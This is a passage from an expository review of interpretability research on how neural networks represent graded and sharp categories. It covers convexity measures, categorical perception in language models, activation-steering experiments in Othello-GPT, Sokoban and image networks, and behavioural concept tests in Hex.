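López-Rubio links the spreading of a concept over several units to its fuzzy boundaries. Several units each learn a slightly different version of "door", so a typical door activates nearly all of them and a borderline door activates only some. The number of active units could then serve as a degree of membership. But a blurred photograph of an ordinary door might also activate only some of the units. Sharp photographs of doubtful doors, such as hatches and garden gates, would test the link better, especially if people had rated how far each one counts as a door.

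The bird and object tests cannot fill this gap, because Klotz and colleagues deliberately reduce every feature to on or off. They do so because they consider it a failure to separate concepts when one feature distinguishes several of them by its strength. If a feature were half as strong for a faintly striped breast as for a boldly striped one, it would count as "on" for both birds.

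## The regions that categories occupy inside a network

Reducing a feature to on or off discards information about how sharply or gradually a category ends. Some researchers, drawing on a theory of human concepts, instead treat each category as a region of activation space. They measure the region's shape and what happens near its edge.

### Concepts as regions around a prototype

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors set out the theory of conceptual spaces in a 2000 book. A conceptual space has one dimension for each relevant quality, such as hue, saturation and lightness for colours. Each object is a point in the space, and the distance between two points corresponds to how different the objects are. A concept is a region of the space. According to *Y & X* (2026), if the relevant qualities are given, learning a concept means finding the boundary of its region.

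Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts, roughly those that many languages have a word for and that people learn without much instruction, occupy convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If red is convex, every shade between two reds is also red. A learner who has seen a few examples can therefore fill in what lies between them. The overlap of two convex regions is also convex, so if "red" and "dark" are convex, "red and dark" is too. "Red or green" is not convex, because the line from a red to a green passes through other colours.

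Convex regions arise if every concept has a prototype and each object falls under the concept whose prototype is nearest. Suppose that vessels differ only in the ratio of their width to their depth, and that the prototypical cup has a ratio of 1 and the prototypical bowl a ratio of 2. The boundary is then at 1.5, the ratio of the wide cup that some people would call a bowl. The degree to which a vessel is a cup could also be defined by distance, as its distance from the bowl prototype divided by the sum of its distances from both prototypes. A vessel with a ratio of 1.1 is then a cup to degree 0.9, and one with a ratio of 1.4 to degree 0.6.

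The nearest-prototype rule still draws a sharp line, since a ratio of 1.49 makes a cup and 1.51 a bowl. One way to get borderline cases is to let each prototype be a small region instead of a point. If any ratio from 0.9 to 1.1 could serve as the prototype of a cup, and any from 1.8 to 2.2 as that of a bowl, the boundary could lie anywhere between 1.35 and 1.65. Vessels in this zone are cups on some choices of prototype and bowls on others, though the zone itself has sharp ends. *Shape space as a conceptual space* (2025) describes the regions for colours as overlapping, which also allows shades to belong partly to two categories.

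### Two measures of convexity

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether categories form convex regions in five networks, one for each kind of data in the table below. All five had first learned from data without category labels. For the "pretrained" version, the researchers froze each network and trained only a linear output layer to name the categories. For the "fine-tuned" version, they trained the output layer together with most or all of the network.

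Their Euclidean measure applies the definition of convexity directly. They took two inputs that the network put in the same category, marked ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between their activation vectors at some layer, and ran the rest of the network from each point. The score is the share of these points that the network also put in that category.

The activation vectors of real inputs may lie on a curved surface, however, so a straight line between two of them can pass through points that no input produces. The graph measure therefore uses only the vectors of real inputs. The researchers linked each vector to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path along these links between two members of a category. The score is the share of vectors between the two endpoints that belong to the category. If a path between two cats passes through four other vectors and three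 of them belong to cats, the score is 0.75. The last column of the table gives the average graph score after the labels were randomly shuffled.

| Data | Categories | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Graph score, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| photographs | 1,000 | 47% | 84% | 0.1% |
| wrist movements | 4 | 72% | 77% | 25% |
| spoken digits | 10 | 64% | 99.9% | 9% |
| newsgroup posts | 20 | 60% | 69% | 5% |
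| blood cells | 8 | 85% | 94% | 13% |

The real scores were well above these baselines for every kind of data and were generally higher after fine-tuning. For wrist movements, Euclidean convexity in the pretrained network rose from about 80% at the first layer measured to 100% at the last. In the pretrained text network, Euclidean convexity rose steeply over the second half of the layers, while graph convexity hardly changed. Graph convexity for blood cells levelled off at 78.4% before fine-tuning and 98.9% after.

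### Why the last layer is always convex

The Euclidean score of 100% at the last layer is not a discovery about networks, because it follows from the form of the output layer. A linear output layer gives class *k* the logit *w*ₖ · *x* + *b*ₖ, where *x* is the activation vector that reaches it. Class *k* wins if its logit is higher than that of every rival *j*, that is, if

(*w*ₖ − *w*ⱼ) · *x* + (*b*ₖ − *b*ⱼ) > 0  for every *j* other than *k*.

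Each of these conditions holds on one side of a flat boundary, and that side is called a half-space. A half-space is convex, and so is the overlap of any number of them. Softmax doesn't change the resulting region, because it keeps the logits in the same order.

Suppose a layer has two units, the weights for "cup", "bowl" and "vase" are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, −1), and every *b* is zero. The point (3, 1) has logits of 6, 2 and −4, and the point (1, −2) has logits of 2, −4 and 1, so the network classifies both as cups. Halfway between them, at (2, −0.5), the logits are 4, −1 and −1.5, each the average of its values at the two ends. "Cup" must have the highest logit there because it has the highest at both ends. The same argument works for any weights, including random ones.

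So only earlier layers are informative for the Euclidean measure. Even there, some of the convexity may come from the output, because most of these networks are transformers. Each transformer layer adds its result to the activations it received, so the vectors just before the last layer may already be close to their final arrangement. Random labels are also a weak baseline, since almost any sensible grouping of the inputs would score higher. A network with random weights would be a better control.

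Graph convexity has no such guarantee, and its values are lower at the last layer. Tětková and colleagues suggest this is because some regions contain several separate clusters, so the path from one cluster to another runs through a different category. The region is still convex, but its members do not fill it. Several prototypes, or a store of examples, would represent such a category better than a single prototype in the middle.

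### Does convexity help?

In Gärdenfors's theory, convex concepts are easier to learn. Tětková and colleagues therefore compared each class's convexity in the pretrained network with the share of its members that the fine-tuned network recognised. The correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity. Both are reliable, but convexity accounts for only 5 or 6% of the variation in recognition between classes. The relationship may not be causal, since a class whose members look alike would probably be both more convex and easier to learn.

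The work later appeared in *Nature Communications*. The university's announcement, *Peeking inside AI brains* (Jensen, 2025), quotes the study's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, as saying that convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn". The early layers give this some support, but the correlations are too small to make convexity a good predictor for any single class.

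In *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found that convexity also correlates with how well vision transformers match human similarity judgements. But raising convexity by fine-tuning did not consistently improve the match, which again suggests that convexity and the match may both depend on something else.

High convexity is weak evidence for or against vagueness, because both measures treat every point as either inside or outside a category, and a convex region can have a sharp or gradual edge.

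### Landmarks instead of directions

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Into the Rabbit Hull*. They first used a sparse autoencoder to describe the activations of the image network DINOv2 in terms of 32,000 directions. Many of these directions were more closely aligned than random directions would be, and some formed nearly opposite pairs, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. If the directions were independent features, most of them should be nearly at right angles to one another. Within a single image, the activation vectors of the patches also changed smoothly from place to place, even after the researchers removed the information about position.

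Some features were also hard to describe as the presence of something in a particular place. One of the most important features for classifying rabbits was active almost everywhere except on the rabbit, yet it disappeared when the researchers masked the rabbit. Someone who saw only where it was active would have taken it for a background feature.

Fel and colleagues propose that a patch's activation vector is a sum of several mixtures, each drawn from its own small group of landmarks:

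*x* = Σᵢ Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ,  with *z*ᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ *z*ᵢⱼ = 1 for each group *i* in use.

Here *a*ᵢⱼ is landmark *j* of group *i*, and *z*ᵢⱼ is its share. One group might contain animals, another colours and another textures, so a patch could be mostly rabbit, brown and fluffy. The possible mixtures within a group fill a convex region with the landmarks at its corners. Points between the corners give natural degrees of membership, such as 0.75 rabbit and 0.25 fox. By contrast, a feature's strength along a direction can be 1, 5 or 50, and there is no value at which something is fully a rabbit.

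These landmarks are extreme cases, whereas the prototypes in the typicality studies were averages. In the banana category, a corner is closer to an ideal banana than to an average one.

The main theoretical argument for the proposal concerns attention, the step in a transformer by which each patch collects information from the others. An attention head takes a weighted average of vectors from all the patches, with positive weights that add up to 1. Its output therefore lies in a convex region whose corners are among those vectors. The layer then adds the outputs of several heads, which gives a sum of mixtures. The mathematics is sound, but like the argument about output layers, it also applies to untrained networks. The vectors also come from the picture itself, so the corners differ from one picture to the next, and the argument gives no reason to think that any corner represents rabbits.

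Fel and colleagues made three measurements, which they call preliminary:

- Straight lines between the activation vectors of two patches soon moved away from all the observed vectors, whereas paths that stepped from neighbour to neighbour stayed close.
- Mixtures of only ten landmarks per picture reproduced the patches at least as accurately as the sparse autoencoder did.
- The landmarks fell into groups that tended to be active together.

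The straight-line result counts against the simplest version of the proposal, because a sum of convex regions is convex and a straight line between two of its points cannot leave it. The result fits better if different patches use different groups of landmarks, which the researchers allow, but many other curved arrangements would also produce it. In a space of 768 dimensions, a point can also lie inside the region and still be far from every observed vector. The success of ten landmarks is more impressive, but they may have had an advantage over a dictionary that has to represent all pictures. A photograph of a rabbit on a lawn is mostly fur and grass, so a few well-chosen vectors could represent much of it under almost any theory.

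Even if the proposal is right, the groups of landmarks that produced a layer's activations cannot be identified from those activations alone. For instance, a regular hexagon is the sum of a triangle and its upside-down copy, but also the sum of three line segments, so it could come from two groups of three landmarks or three groups of two. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and earlier layers to tell which groups were involved. Work on language models has also moved beyond single directions. *MAxBench* (2026), for example, considers flat subspaces and curved surfaces as representations of concepts such as the days of the week.

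### How training stretches the space near a boundary

People often find it easier to tell apart two similar speech sounds from different categories than two from the same category that differ by the same amount. Psychologists call this categorical perception. A network would show the equivalent if its activation vectors moved further when an input crossed a category boundary than when the input changed by the same amount within a category.

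Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, showed mathematically that learning to classify should have this effect. Lowering the usual training error makes the activations carry as much information as possible about the category. With little noise and many units, they do this best if they are most sensitive where the probability of a category changes fastest. Take two categories along a single quality *s*, and let *p*(*s*) be the probability of one of them, with slope *p*′(*s*). The ideal sensitivity is

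*F*(*s*) = *p*′(*s*)² / [*p*(*s*)(1 − *p*(*s*))].

If the noise is the same everywhere, a small step in *s* moves the activation vector a distance proportional to √*F*. For an S-shaped curve *p* = σ(*ks*), √*F* equals *k*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), so a step at the boundary, where *p* is 0.5, moves the vector about five times as far as the same step where *p* is 0.99. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal confirmed the general pattern in small artificial problems and in networks trained to read handwritten digits. They also found that the stretching can peak slightly to one side of the boundary, for example if one category varies more than the other.

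A category can remain vague despite the stretching. The number *k* measures how abruptly the labels change. If a person with a ruler labelled every vessel below 1.5 a cup and every other vessel a bowl, *k* would be very large and nearly all the stretching would occur at 1.5. If many people labelled the vessels, and their labels shifted gradually from "cup" to "bowl", *k* would be small and the stretching would spread over the whole doubtful range. The total distance between the two categories in this formula is the same in both cases. Ideal training therefore reproduces whatever sharpness or vagueness the labels have, which may be one reason networks trained on a single label per picture are so often overconfident.

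### A jump between 9 and 10

In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) looked for such stretching in six language models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters. The models read sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", with numbers from 4 to 20, and Cacioli measured how far the activation vectors moved from each number to the next. The step from 9 to 10, where the number of digits changes, was 1.42 to 2.29 times as long as the average of the other steps, depending on the model. At 15, where the number of digits does not change, the ratio was 0.92 to 1.07.

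Differences in numerical size alone cannot explain the jump. Earlier work found that language models space numbers roughly by their logarithms, which would make the step from 9 to 10 only about 1.05 times the average of the others. Cacioli also compared two formulas for the distances between all pairs of numbers, one using logarithms alone and one adding a constant for pairs on opposite sides of 10. The second formula fitted better in every model, at all the layers chosen for the main analysis. Its advantage was 3.9 to 12.7 times as large at the boundary between 99 and 100 as at the boundary between 9 and 10.

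The jump seems to come mainly from how people write numbers. Most of the models split "10" into more pieces than "9", but the Llama models read each as a single piece and still showed the jump, so the splitting is not necessary for it. Cacioli replaced the numbers with made-up words such as "glorp" and "blicket". There was no consistent boundary effect when the sentences gave no order for the words. When the sentences gave an order, an effect appeared, but it was much weaker than for real numbers.

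A jump in activation space does not show that a model has the corresponding concept either. Only Gemma and Qwen could sort the numbers by digit count when asked, and Qwen put the boundary one or two numbers too high. In one Llama model, Cacioli pushed the activations along the direction separating the two groups. This changed the model's confidence in number comparisons far more at layer 5 than at layer 16, although the geometric effect was stronger in the middle layers.

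Cacioli found no comparable effect for temperature. The six models received values from −20 to 100 °C, with the boundary between cold and hot set at about 22 °C. In all six, the formula without a boundary fitted better than the one with it. The test used numerical temperatures rather than the words "hot" and "cold", and it compared only how well the formulas fitted, so it gives no ratios to compare with 1.42 and 2.29.

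The temperature result is what one would expect if "hot" has no sharp boundary, but also if the models did not represent hot and cold as categories at all in these sentences. What counts as hot also depends on the thing described, since 22 °C is warm for a winter day but cold for a bath. The temperatures range from negative to three-digit numbers, and the jumps where the number of digits changes may have hidden a weaker effect. A better test would keep the number of digits constant, specify what is hot or cold, and look for gentle stretching over a range of temperatures.

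### Unfamiliar pictures and contested words

Some categories may have no clear region. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, compared familiar and unfamiliar categories in two image networks, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They averaged the activation vectors of 100 pictures to get a typical pattern for each category, then measured how far individual pictures departed from it. Cats, dogs and cars each had a fairly consistent pattern, and the cat pattern was closer to the dog pattern than to the car pattern. Microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, were much less consistent. The networks had never learned these as categories, but rangoli designs may also look less alike than cats do.

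Variation within a category sometimes mattered too. Turkish roads differed from the typical pattern of Indian roads, whereas standing cats matched the pattern of sleeping cats about as well as other sleeping cats did. The representation of cats seems quite general, at least for this change of pose.

For contested categories, Ponde and colleagues used two language models, GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large. They divided the average distance between sentences from different categories by the average distance between sentences from the same category, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. The table gives the ratios for cosine distance, with 100 sentences per category.

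| Categories | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| hateful and other tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues suggest that separation weakens as categories become less clear to people. The figures support this only loosely, since BERT separated the two branches of computer science slightly better than it separated computer science from Shakespeare. Besides clarity, the pairs differ in how much their texts have in common. Computer science and Shakespeare have different subjects and vocabularies, while all the tweets came from the 2020 US election. A fairer comparison would use a clear distinction among the same tweets, such as whether the writer supports Biden or Trump.

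The cosine ratio can also be near 1 when the network represents the categories in a usable way. For example, if 1,000 units vary independently and equally within each category, and the categories differ on only one unit, by five standard deviations, a linear probe could separate them with more than 99% accuracy, but the ratio would be only about 1.012. The low ratio for hateful tweets therefore shows that the distinction is not a major feature of the last layer, the only one tested, but not that the distinction is absent or that the models represent it by degrees.

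The evidence for sharp categories is stronger than the evidence for gradual ones, but it comes from digit count, which is sharp by definition. The smooth changes between patches in DINOv2 and the absence of a jump for temperature both favour gradual representations, though neither result includes human judgements of borderline cases. Pictures that change in small steps from a cup to a bowl would allow a direct comparison between networks and people. If a network has learned the vague category, its activations should stretch most over the range where people hesitate, and the stretched region should be about as wide as that range.

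## Changing activations to test whether the network uses a concept

A probe can find information in a network's activations that has no effect on the output. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. On the mainstream philosophical theories they describe, a pattern of activations represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, influences behaviour in a way that suits the task, and can misrepresent the feature. A probe tests only for the information, so researchers change the activations to test for the influence.

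### Adding a vector

Suppose a layer of a Go network has two units, and both have an activation of 1 when a group is in atari and 0 otherwise. The later layers ignore the first unit and compute the capturing move's logit as 3 times the second unit's activation. A probe could detect every atari by putting all its weight on the first unit, even though changing that unit would never change the network's move.

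To find this out, a researcher runs the network up to this layer, replaces the activation vector *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *a* · *v*,

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. Here *v* is the concept vector, often the weights of a probe, and *a* sets the strength of the edit. With *a* = 1 and *v* = (1, 0), the logit in the example does not change. With *v* = (0, 1) it rises by 3.

Almost any large change to the activations will affect the output, so the researcher repeats the edit with a random vector of the same length. In a layer of *d* units, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of about 1/√*d* along any given direction, which is about 0.04 for 512 units. If the output depends on *v*, the random edit should therefore have a much smaller effect.

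Adding a vector shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the network needs that direction. To test whether it does, researchers remove the direction and see whether performance drops. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how language models represent whether an answer is correct, uses both methods and also searches for the smallest number of dimensions that produce the effect.

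### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known intervention of this kind was on Othello-GPT, the network that learned Othello from lists of moves. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network to continue 20 million random games without giving it a board or the rules. Its top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they removed from the training data every game that began with one opening move, a quarter of all possible games.

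Non-linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, far fewer than linear probes. To test whether the network used this internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues picked a disc and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as the opposite colour. Flipping a disc usually changes which moves are legal. If the edited board had *N* legal moves, they took the network's *N* most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves left out.

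In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead used their linear probes for "mine", "theirs" and "empty". These probes provide a vector for each state of each square, so the researchers could edit the network's representation of the board by adding vectors to its activations. In the table, the first two rows come from Li and colleagues and the others from Nanda and colleagues.

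| Edit | Average errors without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| flip a disc, stepwise | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| the same, on boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| flip a disc by adding a vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| the same, in the second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| erase a disc by adding a vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| subtract the vector for "just flipped" | 1.69 | 0.49 |

These are strong results. A random change to the activations might well disrupt the network's moves, but it would be unlikely to produce the legal moves of one particular other board. The network also cannot have learned the legal moves for unreachable boards from its training games. The edited activations represent a board that does not match the moves played, so the internal board can be wrong, as Millière and Buckner require.

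The edits worked properly only when the researchers repeated them at several layers. After a single edit, Li and colleagues saw the next layer restore the disc's original colour. Later layers can still use what earlier layers added to the activations. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the activations to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from. Networks may also repair their own computations after a disturbance. Controlling the network's representation of the board may therefore take edits at several layers, even if one layer is enough to read it.

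Late in the game, the network seems to use its representation of the board together with some shortcut, perhaps because most empty squares are legal moves by then. Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board at this stage, but their edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game. The two-step procedure that *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves, is therefore probably too simple.

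Li and colleagues also trained a copy on games between expert players. In each network, they edited one square of the internal board at a time and measured how much the probability of the network's preferred move changed. In the network trained on random games, almost the only squares that mattered were those that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered in the copy trained on expert games. An internal board can therefore influence something closer to a player's judgement, although these results do not identify any particular concept.

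Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, decoded the board layout from seven language models, but decoding alone doesn't show whether all seven use it. The state of a square is also a completely precise concept, and it is a separate question whether the models represent the board as a set of propositions or as something more like a map.

### Sending a Sokoban player the long way round

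In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues edited a network's representation of what it was about to do. The network plays Sokoban, a game in which the player walks around an 8-by-8 grid with walls and pushes four boxes onto four targets. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, without a built-in program for looking ahead. Its activations form a grid that matches the puzzle, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers.

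Linear probes use the activations at a square to predict the side from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". When drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which Bush and colleagues regard as the network's plan.

For the main experiment, the researchers built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. Without intervention, the network takes the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at the squares of the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. The controls used random vectors of similar magnitude.

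| Layer | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors often succeeded, though their success rate varied widely from one set to the next. With only 32 numbers per square, a random vector has a component of about 0.18 along any given direction. Anything that disturbs the short route may also send the player the other way. Without these controls, a success rate of 56% would have looked more impressive than it is. The 200 levels of each type also come from only 25 designs, rotated and reflected.

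Another experiment is harder to explain as disruption. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that the player needs later. The network solved none of them unless it had extra time before its first move. Adding vectors for part of the right plan let it solve levels without the extra time. But the effect depended on the layer. At the second layer, edits to the player's route were highly successful, while edits to the box's route did no better than random edits.

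### What activates an image feature and what changing it does

Researchers know what a successful edit should do in Othello and Sokoban because the games have rules, but with image features they first have to decide what effect to expect. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, based the expected effect on the pictures that activate each feature. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on the image network CLIP, and a labelling program chose the best of 1,197 labels for each feature and scored how well the label fitted. They then showed a plain white image to LLaVA, a language model that receives its images through CLIP, set one feature to a fixed value, and asked for one word describing the image. They gave the feature a second score for how close this word was in meaning to the feature's label.

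| | Answer close to the label | Answer far from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits well | 18.84% | 19.87% |
| Label fits poorly | 25.03% | 36.26% |

The cutoff between "well" and "poorly", and between "close" and "far", is the average of each score, so the exact shares mean little on their own. If the two scores were unrelated, 17.0% of the features would score high on both, and the real figure is only slightly higher. So a feature that clearly responds to dogs is not much more likely than other features to make LLaVA answer "dog". The test may understate the connection, since a feature with the wrong label can score low even if its effect is perfectly consistent. The test also uses a white image, which is unlike the photographs that normally activate these features.

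In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) raised or lowered one feature in the patches where it was most active, then used a separate network to turn the edited activations back into a picture, so that they could see the effect directly. The pictures that most activated one feature showed birds with pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have stood for the position of the tail or for birds in flight. Raising the feature made the tail whiter.

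To measure how much these edited pictures help, they asked a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, which of two new photographs would activate a feature more. They tested 1,000 features for each combination of image network and data set. For bird features in the network DINOv3, the language model was right 66.3% of the time after seeing only high-activation pictures and 68.2% when it also saw the edited ones. Adding low-activation pictures instead raised the score to 73.0%, and using all three kinds raised it to 74.8%. Adding edited pictures to the high- and low-activation ones improved the score in seven of eight comparisons. The edited pictures therefore add some information, but less than low-activation pictures do.

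These edits show what a feature means, but not whether the network uses it. If an edit makes the bird's tail whiter, the direction carries information about whiteness that the picture-making network can use, but a bird classifier working from the same activations might still name the same species. Gu and colleagues point out that a change in the predicted species, in turn, does not reveal which visual property the edit changed. Showing that a network uses a particular visual concept therefore requires both kinds of test.

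### Unit tests for concepts

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022), Lovering and Pavlick, who had both worked on the Hex study, set out to combine such tests. They turned several of the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for concepts into tests that a network can pass or fail. Their images show simple shapes, and each of 18 made-up words stands for a combination of layout, shape and outline. For example, a "dax" is a horizontal row of ovals with a clean outline. They tested five networks, three of them pretrained on large image collections.

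The networks largely passed three of the tests:

- Words should follow the right properties. When only the shape, layout or outline changed, the networks named about 98% of the images correctly. In a harder version, 99% of a word's training images had the same colour, and the pretrained networks still got about 75% right on images without this link, where guessing gives 5.6%.
- A property should have the same representation in different combinations. Probes that had learned to recognise a property from some words usually recognised it in others, though accuracy fell to around 75% when they had seen each property in only one word.
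- Removing one property should leave the others intact. After the researchers removed the direction for layout, the layout probe did little better than chance or worse, while the probes for shape and outline mostly still worked.

All five networks failed the causality test. With layout removed, the system should no longer have been able to tell a "dax" from a word that differs only in layout, but it still told them apart far more often than chance.

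The Go layer with two atari units shows how this can happen. Removing the unit that the probe uses leaves the other one, which carries all the information required for the output. Lovering and Pavlick removed only the most prominent direction for each property, and when they removed more, performance got worse for all properties. They also suggest that the networks may represent "dax" as a whole, separately from "oval" and "horizontal". In line with this, words became recognisable only after their properties did. But before the last layer, most mistakes about words did not match those predicted from the mistakes about properties.

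The failure does not show what the pretrained networks use when they do their own tasks. The networks had never learned the made-up words, so the researchers trained a linear classifier on their activations to output those words. The test therefore compared two readouts that the researchers had added, and found that the readouts relied on partly different directions.

Later work shows that networks can meet a similar condition. The legality of an Othello move also depends on a combination of simpler facts: the square is empty, the discs next to it are the opponent's, and the disc at the end of the line is the player's own. Changing how Othello-GPT represents one of these facts changes its predicted moves as the rules require. The results may differ partly because the Othello edits covered several layers, while Lovering and Pavlick changed only the final activations. Nobody seems to have repeated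 their test with the newer methods.

### Edits outside the normal range

An edit can also change the output when the network does not normally use the edited unit. Suppose a third unit in the Go layer normally varies between 0 and 2 and is slightly more active for thick groups. A later layer adds the amount by which this unit exceeds 10, if any, to the logit for a distant move. The unit never reaches 10 in ordinary positions, so the network never uses it in play. But if a researcher adds 12 to the unit, the logit rises by 2 to 4, and the network appears to respond to thickness. Adding a random vector of the same length would probably have little effect, so the usual control would not reveal the mistake.

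*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examined three popular methods of changing activations and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution. Edits along a single average direction did this while still having the intended effect on behaviour.

Researchers can check whether an edit has simply disrupted the network by comparing edited vectors with ordinary ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the edited vectors were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long as the originals, and ordinary vectors at the same positions differed from one another by about as much. The edits moved the activations about equally far at several positions in the text but had the expected effect at only one of them, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the effect.

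Even an edited activation of normal length can be unrealistic if real activations lie on a curved surface, because adding more of one vector follows a straight line and can leave that surface. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compared straight and curved edits in a language model that predicts numbers. Straight edits tended to produce predictions that fitted neither the old distribution nor the new one, while edits that followed the curve of the real activations stayed much closer to the target. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also tests the reverse, by searching for edits that produce a natural sequence of outputs and checking whether they follow the curve.

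Even a successful edit within the normal range does not show that *v* is the direction the network relies on, because any direction that overlaps enough with the right one will also work. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the board edits in networks that had learned more than one version of Othello's rules. The probe vectors for two versions were only moderately similar, but vectors from one version could edit the other version's boards about as well as that version's own vectors could.

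Another method, activation patching, uses activations from a real run instead of an invented vector. The researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies some of the activations from one run into the other. Tryphon's forum thread has a suitable pair of Go positions: the wall with its cutting point open, and the same wall with an imagined white stone on that point. If copying a few activations from the second position into the first made the network stop defending the wall, those activations would carry information about something the extra stone changes. That might be thickness, or only whether Black can cut there.

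### Turning a concept up by degrees

Since *a* can take any value, an edit can add half a concept vector or a tenth of one. The output will often change smoothly, but this alone is weak evidence that the concept is graded. If the edited activations feed directly into the output layer, each logit changes linearly with *a*, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities that change smoothly. Suppose there are two labels, and the first label's logit starts 4 below the second's and gains 2 relative to it for each unit of *a*. The first label's probability at *a* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is then 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. These probabilities would be the same for a vague distinction, such as "cup" versus "bowl", as for a sharp one, such as "atari" versus "no atari".

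A smooth average can also result from sharp changes in individual levels. In the Sokoban study, success was highest at moderate values of *a*, because weak edits did too little and strong ones probably pushed the activations out of their normal range. But in each level the player either takes the long route or does not. If the player's choice switches abruptly at a different value of *a* in each level, the share of successes will still rise gradually. A sudden switch is also compatible with a graded representation, since the network has to output one move however finely it compares the alternatives.

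An edit would be more telling if its intermediate strengths reproduced real borderline cases. Adding half of a thickness vector to the activations for a weak wall should make them resemble those for walls that players call somewhat thick, and the network's choice of moves should shift accordingly. One could measure how close to its own wall the network prefers to play, as the proverb in Tryphon's title suggests. This test would work only if the added vector did not simply represent one more stone on the board.

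Gu and colleagues come closest to measuring gradedness in image models. They varied the strength of an edit in steps and recorded how the target feature responded. For features of single patches, the response went in the intended direction 64.4% of the time and correlated with edit strength at 0.71. For features of the whole image, which they edited through combinations of patch features, the figures were 87.0% and 0.93. In one series of pictures, a bird's neck changed gradually from brown to grey with black spots. Some directions in these networks therefore control a visual property by degrees. Gu and colleagues did not compare the steps with human judgements, so the pictures do not show whether the network's categories change over the same range in which people would hesitate to call the neck brown.

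## Testing whether networks apply concepts correctly

Researchers can also run a controlled behavioural test, which changes the input rather than the activations. They give the network inputs that differ only in what matters to one concept, and check whether the output changes as it should. If a Go program has the concept of atari, its judgement of a group should change when researchers add an enemy stone that fills one of the group's last two liberties, but not when they move a stone on the far side of the board. The test works on any system, including closed ones, and cannot push activations out of their normal range as editing them can. On its own, though, it does not show how the network reaches its answer.

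### Forced moves and dead cells in Hex

Lovering and colleagues built 100 test boards for each of the nine Hex concepts they had probed. On the boards for the bridge, each player needs only the bridge to complete a winning chain. White fills one of the bridge's two empty cells, and Black must fill the other or lose. The researchers repeated the tests at 21 points during training, with the policy network alone and with tree search added. By the end of training, the program could use all seven of the concepts that help a player connect.

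The other two concepts concern cells that no longer matter. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whoever fills it, and a captured cell effectively belongs to one player already. The program passed a test if it finished the game against itself without filling the cell. At the end of training, it still failed 25% of these tests. Probes could detect both concepts, though less well than the other concepts. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* cites this result as an example of a network encoding information without acting on it.

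The failures may be less serious than they seem, because training rewarded the program for winning but not for winning quickly. Once every move wins, filling a dead cell does no harm. In one position where Black was certain to win, the network gave most moves a value above 0.98 out of 1, and the program took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Lovering and colleagues don't think such moves are necessarily mistakes, which is why they forced the play in their other tests. A stricter count would include only dead cells the program fills while the outcome is still uncertain, when a wasted move can lose the game.

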